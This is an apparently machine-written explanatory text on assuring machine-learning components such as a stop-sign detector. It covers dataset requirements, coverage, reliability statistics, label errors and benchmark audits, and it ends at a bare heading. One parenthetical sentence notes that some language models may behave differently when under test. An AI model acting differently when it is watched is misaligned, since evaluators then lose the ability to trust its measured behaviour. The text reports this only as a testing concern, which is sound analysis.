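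Engineers can also examine which features a trained model uses. DeGrave and colleagues produced *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and these often highlighted the left-right markers. The researchers already knew that the markers are irrelevant to the disease, which the maps don't show. A saliency map would be of little use for the red octagon, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. The engineers would do better to recolour the sign and see whether the output changes, but they would have to suspect colour first.

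### Whether a good inductive bias makes the problem rare

An engineer might object that thought experiments exaggerate the danger, because training rarely returns the many absurd functions that fit any training set, and pretrained models have seen so many images that they are unlikely to confuse a stop sign with the colour red. Some evidence supports this. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained network was more accurate on every test in the table, and pairs of its models disagreed at most about half as often. In CoinRun, moving a few coins was enough to change what most agents learned.

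The objection is a good reason to start from a pretrained model, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular detector. The pretrained models' scores still varied on the stress tests, and with altered contrast they varied more than those of ResNet-50. Whether an inductive bias is good also depends on the requirement. The agent that preferred the yellow gem would have behaved correctly if its designers had wanted yellow things. A claim that a model's bias suits stop signs is a claim about what the model does when colour, shape and meaning don't occur together, and the ordinary test set contains no evidence about that.

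A failure can also be rare across all images but frequent for one car. If the detector fails only on bleached signs, its error rate over all images may be tiny, but a car that passes the same bleached sign on the way to work would run it every morning.

The company can look for some of these cases without labelling more images. It can train several detectors with different seeds, run them on ordinary road footage, and have people examine the frames where the detectors' outputs differ. This would find the bleached sign if at least one detector had learned something other than colour. If all of them had learned the colour rule, they would all miss the sign, and their outputs would not differ.

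## Evidence about the data

Reviewers can examine a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, when faults are still fairly easy to fix. If the photographs for the stop-sign detector include no bleached signs, the makers can photograph some. But reviewers can only judge whether a dataset is good enough if somebody has written down what it should contain and why.

### From a requirement to a check

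Picard and colleagues propose three documents for this purpose. A *dataset definition standard* collects recommendations for datasets in general, about 50 in their first version. A *dataset requirement specification* states what one particular dataset must contain. A *dataset verification plan* gives a procedure for checking each requirement. One example from their railway-signal reader goes through these steps:

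1. The system requirement says that the reader must work day and night.
2. The team translates this into something measurable. "Day and night" could mean a range of light levels or a range of elevations of the sun, which affects shadows and lens flare.
3. The specification sets the share of images that should fall into each band of sun elevation.
4. A program works out the sun's elevation for each image from the time and the camera's GPS position, counts the images in each band, and compares the counts with the specification. The error in each band must not exceed 10%.

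The program needs times and positions, so the team has to write the verification plan before collecting the images. The team also has to say what "10%" means. If it means ten percentage points, a band that should contain 8% of the images could be empty and still pass.

These steps show at most that the dataset matches its specification. AMLAS, the process that Paterson and colleagues use to build safety cases for learned components, adds a *data requirements justification report*, in which developers explain why they believe that data meeting the specification are good enough to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. This is harder to justify, because most of the features that matter don't appear in the system requirement.

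Picard and colleagues find these features by following the light from its source to the camera's sensor and noting everything that could change the image, such as rain or the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the picture. Train drivers can add features from experience, such as speed. But a model may be sensitive to something that makes no difference to a driver, such as temperature, and the team may have to write the specification before choosing a model. Picard and colleagues therefore suggest revising the specification as the model develops.

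### Lists of properties

AMLAS requires developers to consider four properties of their data. Paterson and colleagues illustrate these properties with requirements for the stop-sign detector and answers a developer might give.

| Property | Meaning | Example requirement | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data represent the system and its operating environment | Images resemble those from the car's camera; all signs are ones found on UK roads | The camera differs but is comparable; the images come from Germany, and those with irrelevant signs must go |
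| Completeness | The data include the listed operating conditions for every class | There are samples of each viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so the developers added synthetic images |
| Accuracy | Variation in collection, processing and labelling stays within acceptable limits | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers received training, and someone checked a random sample |
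| Balance | Each class has enough samples | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |

The answer about German images would satisfy the requirement as written. But Germans drive on the right, so most of the remaining signs stand on the right of the road. A model could learn to look for them there, whereas in the UK most of them stand on the left.

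Balancing the classes in the training data can also make a model's probabilities wrong in operation. Suppose half the training images contain a stop sign, but only 1 in 100 images from the road does. If the model correctly learns the training proportions and gives an image a 90% probability of containing a sign, the odds are 9 to 1 in the training data but 9 to 99 on the road, or a probability of about 8%. Picard and colleagues recommend keeping classes in the proportions met in operation and justifying any difference. Developers can correct the probabilities with a simple formula, but only if they know both proportions.

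The nine areas of confidence that Banks and Ashmore propose correspond to DO-178C's checks on low-level requirements as follows:

| The training data should… | Corresponding check on low-level requirements |
|---|---|
| D1: relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceable; algorithmically correct |
| D2: contain no bias | Algorithmically correct |
| D3: be sufficient | Compliant with high-level requirements |
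| D4: be syntactically and semantically correct | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| D5: address normal and robustness behaviours | Compliant with high-level requirements |
| D6: be self-consistent | Accurate and consistent |
| D7: conform to standards | Conforming to standards |
| D8: be compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer |
| D9: be verifiable | Verifiable |

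Every check has at least one counterpart among the nine areas, which Banks and Ashmore take to suggest that the areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The mapping doesn't really support this, because only D1, D7, D8 and D9 are the sole counterpart of some check. A developer could drop any one of the other five and every check would still have a counterpart. D7 to D9 are also the areas that Banks and Ashmore consider unchanged from ordinary software. Examples such as the smooth landing on a wet strip are better evidence that consistency matters.

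The two lists overlap a good deal. For example, completeness in AMLAS covers much of D3 and D5. But AMLAS has no separate entry for contradictory examples. Banks and Ashmore cover bias in general but have no separate entry for the number of samples in each class. They also want the data to include sensor failures.

Neither list includes independence between datasets, although AMLAS separately requires developers to keep the verification data away from the people who build the model. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, does include it among nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*). Developers violate independence if they put neighbouring frames of one video into both the training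 and the test set. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe research on two public driving datasets whose training and test recordings often came from the same places. Measured performance fell significantly when researchers used separate locations for training and testing.

### Covering combinations of conditions

The completeness requirement in AMLAS refers to a table of six conditions:

- rain: none, low, medium or high
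- fog: none, low, medium or high
- glare: none, or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark
- obscuration of the sign: none, 10% or 50%
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

Together they allow

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, so someone has to decide whether, say, strong glare can occur in thick fog. If every combination is viable, full coverage needs at least 1,728 images of stop signs and the same number for every other class.

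*Pairwise coverage* requires far fewer images. Every value of one condition must occur at least once with every value of each other condition. There are 3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183 such pairs, and each image contains 15 of them. Developers need at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs of values, and 25 images are always enough. The developers can number 25 images by two digits i and j, each from 0 to 4, and set the six conditions to the remainders of i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j after division by 5. Across the 25 images, any two of these remainders take each of the 25 possible pairs of values exactly once. Where a condition has fewer than five values, the developers can replace the surplus numbers with any permitted value.

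| Coverage | Items to cover | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 21 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 183 | between 16 and 25 |
| Every combination | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Pairwise coverage is reasonable if failures depend on at most two conditions. But Paterson and colleagues give an example of a particularly challenging case that involves three: fog, an obscured sign and low light. Fog, obscuration and ambient light have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so a set of 25 images must miss at least 11 of them. Under AMLAS, experts deliberately add such cases to the verification data.

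Full coverage would include all 36 combinations, but one image of each would still be weak evidence. A single photograph of a damaged sign in fog gives the model little to learn from and shows almost nothing about how reliably the model recognises such signs.

Neither kind of coverage helps with conditions that nobody listed. The table omits snow, although artificial snow made the recogniser tested by Sahu and Carlan miss almost a third of its stop signs. It also omits distance, although the detector has to work at up to 80 metres, so a dataset could contain all 1,728 combinations photographed from 10 metres away. Adding four levels of snow and four bands of distance would raise the number of combinations to 27,648, and a dataset that covered all of the old list might cover only 6.25% of the new one. Pairwise coverage of the longer list would still take fewer than 50 images.

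When developers know that they lack data for some condition, they can sometimes operate the system under restrictions until they collect more. Banks and Ashmore, for example, suggest limiting where their unmanned aircraft may fly until the data are available.

### Why engineers struggle to specify data

The ten practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed for their study of training data and runtime monitors reported problems beyond the lack of a list of weather conditions. Four said they had no guidelines for selecting data. Selection often followed poorly documented habits that had developed over time. One practitioner pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road does not specify the type of road. Three said the system's operating conditions were unclear. Five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One of these five noted that ISO 26262,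 the road-vehicle standard, gives failure rates for hardware but takes a purely process-based approach to software.

A second study from the same year, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), reported similar problems, as well as inconsistent labels. It drew on interviews with 19 people from five companies in or supplying the Swedish car industry. One wondered how to measure whether a dataset contains enough variety of children as well as enough children. Another said that objects had one class in one image and a different class in the next, because hundreds of labellers had interpreted the instructions differently. This participant considered the inconsistent classes a bigger problem than bounding boxes that were a couple of pixels out.

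At a workshop on the results, practitioners narrowly ranked consistent labelling as the most pressing problem with annotation. It received five of 31 votes (16%), while several other problems received four each. Nobody voted for pixel precision. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that data requirements often cover properties such as size and balance but overlook those of the labels.

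The interviews record what practitioners find difficult but don't measure how much harm the difficulties cause. They suggest that lists like the one in AMLAS will not be enough by themselves, because telling an engineer that the data must be complete doesn't explain what "varying weather conditions" means.

### Data requirements from causal models

In 2025, Heyn and colleagues proposed deriving data requirements from *causal models*, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Such a diagram can show a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. Sunrise, for example, brings both birdsong and warmth, so a model trained on mornings might use birdsong to predict warmth. Engineers can apply a rule called *d-separation* to the diagram to find which variables they must account for to block such misleading connections.

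Two engineers from Siemens and two researchers tried this in three workshops on a prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The prototype measures temperature, magnetic flux and vibration. The engineers knew that a cooling fault heats the motor and changes its magnetic flux. They also knew that a broken fan blade can cause both vibration and a cooling fault, and that a hot room affects the temperature sensor because it sits outside the motor. The diagram led to three data requirements:

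- The training data include motors in which a mechanical fault causes vibration but no cooling fault.
- They include cooling faults at different room temperatures.
- They include characteristic sensor noise.

The diagram also led to requirements for the model, such as a rule against classifying cooling faults from vibration alone.

Each of the first two requirements comes with a reason, which is an improvement on "varying conditions". A reviewer who doubts either requirement can ask whether the corresponding arrow belongs in the diagram. Some of the diagram's assumptions can also be tested. For example, it implies that vibration is independent of room temperature. If a monitor finds a correlation between the two during operation, either the diagram was wrong or the environment has changed.

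One of the tests is less convincing. The diagram implies that room temperature makes no further difference to the classification once the three sensor readings are known. Heyn and colleagues suggest testing this by causing faults at different room temperatures and checking that the probability of detection stays the same. But any model whose only inputs are those readings meets the condition automatically, even if it mistakes a hot room for a fault. The test is still worth doing, but it checks whether the model works in hot rooms, which the condition does not guarantee.

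Heyn and colleagues call the paper a vision and leave the most important questions to further research. Nobody has yet shown that data chosen this way make a model more robust, or how to tell when a diagram includes enough knowledge. If no engineer had thought of the hot room, it would have been missing from the diagram as well as from the data.

### Legal requirements and standards

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. Providers must also address the data's origin, labelling, possible biases and gaps, and their own assumptions about what the data measure. Under this last duty, a company that predicts medical costs as a proxy label for health needs would have to state that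 assumption.

These duties do not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 the EU published a regulation amending the Act. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the changes were made partly because the supporting standards were late. Even after the new dates, Article 10 will not apply directly to the stop-sign detector, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety legislation. Future rules under that legislation will, however, have to take the Act's requirements into account.

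The European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is one of the unfinished standards, and the German standards body still listed it as a project in August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it includes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These closely match the terms of Article 10. The working group's convenor presents an outline from June 2025 in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, and it has a separate section on annotations.

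ISO/IEC 5259, a voluntary international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, has been available since 2024. Part 2 contains a quality model and measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. A general standard like this can require a company to decide, for example, how much data from snowy conditions its dataset needs, but the company still has to work out the amount.

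In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA expects applicants to write data quality requirements that cover origin, annotation, accuracy, traceability, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and independence between the training, validation and test sets. This list is closer to the engineering lists than Article 10 is. The paper is guidance rather than law, and in November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications.

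### Whether good data are sufficient or necessary

Even if a dataset passes every check described so far, no property of the data alone can ensure that the trained algorithm satisfies its safety requirements. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers were all trained on the same dataset, yet they performed very differently on pixelated images. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* states that training data must be sufficient to ensure that the safety requirements are satisfied. Its description includes a condition that performance must not fall significantly between training and test data, which nobody can check without a model.

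AMLAS makes the more careful claim that the data requirements are sufficient to make it *possible* to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements. Training may still produce a model that doesn't satisfy them, so developers need separate evidence about the trained model.

A model can learn correct behaviour from faulty data, so Picard and colleagues go too far when they write that learning from inadequate data "leads inevitably to an inadequate behaviour". Suppose labellers mark 20% of images wrongly, entirely at random. Among images of any given kind, 80% still have the right label, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind will be right every time. On a test set with the same random errors, however, this model would appear to be wrong on 20% of the images.

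The design of the model can also compensate for a fault in the data, as a convolutional network might have done with the misleading pictures of stars and moons. Other parts of the system may also help, such as a monitor that overrides the component when its output looks unsafe. The component may then still be inadequate even though the whole system is safe. Banks and Ashmore warn that such containment could cancel the benefits of using machine learning, and one practitioner in the ten interviews objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor.

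Good data are therefore not strictly necessary, but developers who compensate for flawed data in some other way still need evidence about the data. They need to know what kind of label errors the data contain as well as how many, because random errors average out but errors from habitually skipping faded signs do not. To find out, they would need to have careful reviewers relabel a sample of the images and look at where the errors fall.

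## What test results can justify

Reviewers can check a dataset before training, but the detector's makers have to test the trained model to see how it handles new images. Suppose it classifies 3,000 of them correctly. A detector that fails on 1 image in 10,000 would pass the same test about three times in four, so the makers can't conclude that theirs never fails. They can rule out much higher failure rates, but only if the test meets certain conditions.

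### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the detector fails on an image from operation. If each image is an independent trial, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can choose a failure rate p that they want to exclude, and make n so large that a detector with that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

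The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 billion to exclude a rate of 1 in a billion.

Statisticians call the result 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This means that a detector with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this detector is good enough, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test. If engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4.7/p tests to make the same claim, or about 4,740 tests when p is 1 in 1,000.

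The argument has four premises:

- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation.
- The results are independent of one another.
- The *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output counts as correct, is right.
- The component and its environment stay the same after the test.

Running more tests does not make up for a false assumption, such as that the test cases represent operating conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often have test cases already, but that these don't follow the distribution met in operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. They knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

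### Very low failure rates

Safety requirements usually limit failures per hour or per mile, so three billion tests are less feasible than they may sound for a detector that processes 10 images per second. For civil aircraft, the most frequently quoted limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. But one machine would take about 342,000 years to complete 3 billion hours without a failure.

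In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long engineers would have to wait for a single failure of a system that has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If they tested one copy, they would wait 1,141,550 years on average. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still leave the rate very uncertain. Faster testing helps in unusual cases. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 16 days. But a flight control system receives 10 or more inputs per second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Somebody must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

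*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Less severe accidents are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure bound requires only about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

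Standards deal with this differently. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation guidance DO-178A, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Under 1991 guidelines for the British nuclear industry, nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. About 30,000 failure-free tests can support a claim of that failure rate, and the designers have to get the rest of the required safety from other equipment.

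Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should quantify reliability where they can, because those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. He accepts that quantifying reliability won't always be practical.

### Evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods include what the engineers knew before the test, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

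If the assessor starts out knowing nothing, this helps very little. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, such an assessor should give the program a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 95% chance of surviving another 53. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to hold that belief before the test begins.

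Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how much a strong prior can reduce the road testing needed. They ask the assessor how confident she is, before road testing, that the car meets its engineering target, here a death rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of the human rate p. They then take the least favourable prior consistent with her answer. When the car has caused no deaths, this prior puts all the remaining probability just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect.

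Suppose she is 90% confident. Her odds that the car is safe enough are 9 to 1, and a claim with 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. A car at the target rate survives n miles without a death with a probability of about e^(−εn), and a car just above the human rate with a probability of about e^(−pn). The miles therefore multiply her odds by e^((p − ε)n), and she needs

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

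That is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. If she is only 10% confident at the start, she needs 476 million miles to move her odds from 1:9 to 19:1.

The saving is real only if the prior belief is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a subsystem might stop the car before it hits an obstacle, but it would not register that the detector had missed a stop sign. Strong prior evidence for the learned component itself is hard to find. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) observes that machine learning rules out most established methods for gaining assurance, and gives this as a reason operational testing matters more. If the assessor has no evidence about rates below the target ε, no number of miles will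 support a claim that the true rate is below it.

### Repeated frames

Consecutive video frames provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because their results are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such tests with two probabilities. X is the probability that an execution fails, and Λ is the probability that an execution fails given that the previous one did. If the results are independent, the two are equal. With video, Λ is much larger than X, because misses tend to persist from frame to frame.

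Suppose X is 1 in 1,000 and Λ is 0.95, so that a failure lasts for 20 frames on average. New failures begin about once in 20,000 frames. The probability of 3,000 consecutive frames without a failure is about 86%, instead of the 5% used in the zero-failure bound. A detector with the failure rate the engineers wanted to exclude would usually pass the test.

Counting signs is safer than counting frames. If each sign appears in 40 frames, 3,000 frames show 75 signs, and 75 successes rule out only failure rates of about 1 sign in 26 or higher. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 signs, or about 120,000 frames. Even this may be too few if the signs are in the same town and the company filmed them on the same sunny day.

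In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) similarly count each decision that a car's safety monitor makes, rather than each sensor reading. They still consider these decisions approximately independent at best, because successive decisions may depend on one another. Assessors can vary the independence assumption to see how much their conclusions change.

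### Retraining and repeated attempts

Retraining a detector after a test makes it a new component, so the old results no longer apply to it directly. If the test exposes a failure, the makers will want to correct it, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program, and that only long operation without a failure can show that a correction has not made it worse. Even when corrections succeed, the gains shrink. In their data from a command and control system, total test time rose nearly 12-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 in the same units.

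The makers can also get a good result by trying often enough. Suppose they train 20 detectors, each of which fails on exactly 1 image in 1,000. They test each one on its own set of 2,995 new images and keep any that makes no mistakes. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They can avoid this by choosing a detector first and then testing only that one on images they have never used. (A component may also behave differently because it is under test, which is a concern with some language models.)

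### Labels from the training process

So far we have assumed that the test oracle is correct. The detector's oracle is a set of labels, which may contain the same mistakes as the training labels. The test measures d(h, t), how often the model disagrees with the labels, but the company needs to know d(h, r), how often the model disagrees with the requirement.

The upper bound on d(h, r) from the first section holds for any three functions, so the roles can be exchanged:

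d(t, r) ≤ d(h, t) + d(h, r)

d(h, t) ≤ d(h, r) + d(t, r)

Each line gives a lower limit on d(h, r). Together with the original bound, they yield

|d(h, t) − d(t, r)| ≤ d(h, r) ≤ d(h, t) + d(t, r)

Suppose the test labels are wrong on 3% of inputs and the detector has a measured error of 1%. Its true error is then between 2% and 4%. With 10,000 images, of which 300 have wrong labels, the possibilities look like this:

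| Detector | Disagrees with right labels | Disagrees with wrong labels | Measured errors | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error 1%, best case | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Measured error 1%, worst case | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Perfect | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A company that chooses the detector with the lowest measured error would reject the perfect one. The measured error of the other two is suspiciously low. They disagree with the labels on only 100 images, so they must have reproduced at least 200 of the labellers' 300 mistakes. Random mistakes would be very hard to predict from an image, so a detector with this score has probably learned the habits behind the mistakes, such as skipping faded signs. That would put its true error nearer to 4%.

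More images with the same kind of labels narrow the confidence interval but don't correct for errors in the labels. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates the *integrity* of evidence, which includes the width of a confidence interval, from its *validity*. If the detector agreed with the labels on 2,995 images in a row, its makers could be 95% confident that d(h, t) was below 0.1%. If the labels were wrong on 3% of inputs, the detector's true error would then be between 2.9% and 3.1%.

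A test set labelled by the same process as the training data therefore measures whether the component conforms to the data, not whether it meets the requirement. To show with the upper bound that the true error is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs d(h, t) + d(t, r) to be below 1 in 1,000, so the labels must be more reliable than the detector is required to be.

### Errors in published tests

An error rate of 3% in test labels is not unusual. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. For ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, they estimated at least 6%.

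Tests of programming ability have worse problems, even though a computer rather than a labeller decides whether each answer is correct. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which an AI model has to repair a reported fault in real software. The oracle is a set of automated tests run on the repaired program. People checked the tasks before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, and many developers used it to measure progress.

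In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks were limiting the scores. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution and the rest were sound, a flawless programmer would score 83.6%, only slightly more than the best model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

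The audit probably underestimates the number of bad tests. It examined tasks that models often failed, and few of those would have tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests let models pass. The audit also found that models had learned from some of the tasks' published solutions during training, so a high score may reflect memory rather than skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. OpenAI uses benchmark results like these when deciding whether to release a model.

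### Independent labels

The detector's makers can reduce d(t, r) by having different people label the test set, working from the requirement instead of the original labelling instructions. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning. But new photographs labelled by the original team would meet this requirement, and the labels would still contain the same kinds of mistakes.

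It helps even more if the new labellers have better information than the detector. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can use later observations to judge an earlier decision by a car's safety monitor. If the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, the recorded data show whether it turned out to be safe. Similarly, a stop sign that is hard to make out at 80 metres may be clear at 10, so a labeller can use the later frame to label the earlier one.

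Later observations are less useful when the component's decision has changed what happened. If the monitor made the car brake and nothing went wrong, braking may or may not have been necessary. The engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so the label depends on their simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about such labels out of their statistical model.

Salako and Muhammad also show why a record of failures should include each failure's type. In one of their examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms and two are missed dangers. If the log gives only the total of four failures, the monitor could have missed anywhere from zero to four dangers. They find that an assessor who uses such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

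Independent labellers can still make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem for programs that separate teams write for the same task. The programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose two labellers are never wrong on 95% of images and are each wrong on 40% of the rest, so each is wrong on 2% of all images. If their mistakes were spread evenly, both would be wrong on 0.04% of images, but here both are wrong on 0.8%, or 20 times as many. Comparing their labels would not reveal these shared mistakes. No number of labellers can find the right label for an image if the company hasn't decided what it requires.

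### Separate tests for separate situations

A random sample may contain very few of the situations that matter most. If 1% of the images in operation show snow, a test of 3,000 random images includes about 30 of them. Thirty correct answers exclude only failure rates of about 9.5% or more in snow. In a *stratified* test, engineers divide operation into situations and test each one separately, so they can use 3,000 snowy images and exclude 1 in 1,000 there too. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of operation and has a failure rate pᵢ, the overall rate is

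p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The share of signs seen in each situation can greatly affect the overall miss rate. Sahu and Carlan measured miss rates of 3.33% in the original images and 32.6% in artificial snow. At those rates, a recogniser would miss about 3.6% of signs if 1% of them were seen in snow, and about 9.2% if 20% were. A company that expands into a snowier country can recalculate the overall rate without a new test, provided that the recogniser's miss rate within each situation stays the same.

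Engineers can also stage situations that are too rare to wait for. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), they re-enact a rare traffic scenario 1,000 times on a test track, choosing the details of each run at random from a distribution they have already estimated. The framework assumes that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test, so k failures in n runs give an estimated failure rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is about 1 in 1,000. The less closely the staged runs match real traffic, the less reliable this estimate is.

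Stratified tests need more data in total. If the company makes separate claims about 20 situations and wants 95% confidence that all of them are true, it needs about 6/p failure-free tests in each situation instead of 3/p. If p is 1 in 1,000, that is about 120,000 tests in total. *CUBICS* (2026) argues that using limited evidence about rare events efficiently requires models that take context into account. Like any check on the coverage of conditions, a stratified test also depends on somebody having listed the right situations.

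### Searching for failures

Testers can look for inputs on which the detector is likely to fail, instead of sampling inputs from operation. Sahu and Carlan call a test dataset "good" if it contains problematic inputs that uncover defects, so they expect measured performance to drop when testers add such inputs. Developers can use the drop to decide what to work on, but not to estimate how often the component fails in operation, because the testers chose the inputs for their difficulty. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a counterexample shows that failure is possible, but not whether the failure rate meets a required bound.

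A search that finds nothing doesn't justify the zero-failure bound either. The testers may not have tried the conditions that cause failures. For example, 3,000 attempts with fog and glare will not expose a problem with bleached signs. Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs remain untested and that there is no guarantee how the system will handle them. They suggest monitors that restrict the component's output when it receives unfamiliar inputs.

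*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a way to combine searching with statistics for ordinary programs. Engineers divide the possible inputs into regions, settle some by reasoning about the program's code, sample the others, and add up the remaining uncertainty. The method is most useful when failures are rare but concentrated in a few regions. For the detector, one such region would be "images of bleached stop signs", which engineers can't define in terms of pixels.

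Testers also need to decide when to stop. An ordinary 95% bound assumes that they fixed the number of tests in advance, so it no longer holds if they check the results every day and stop when the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a bound that allows for this. It applies to the *missing mass*, the probability of failures that have not yet appeared in testing. The method updates an upper limit as the tests proceed, and with high probability this limit never falls below the true missing mass. Testers can therefore stop as soon as the limit drops below their chosen threshold.

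The limit has to depend on the test results because, before testing, nobody can rule out an enormous number of different failures, each too rare to show up soon. The method also needs an oracle that recognises failures. If the test labels omit faded signs, missing one never counts as a failure, so the limit can fall below the threshold while the car still drives through them.

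## Proofs and operating limits stated apart from the data

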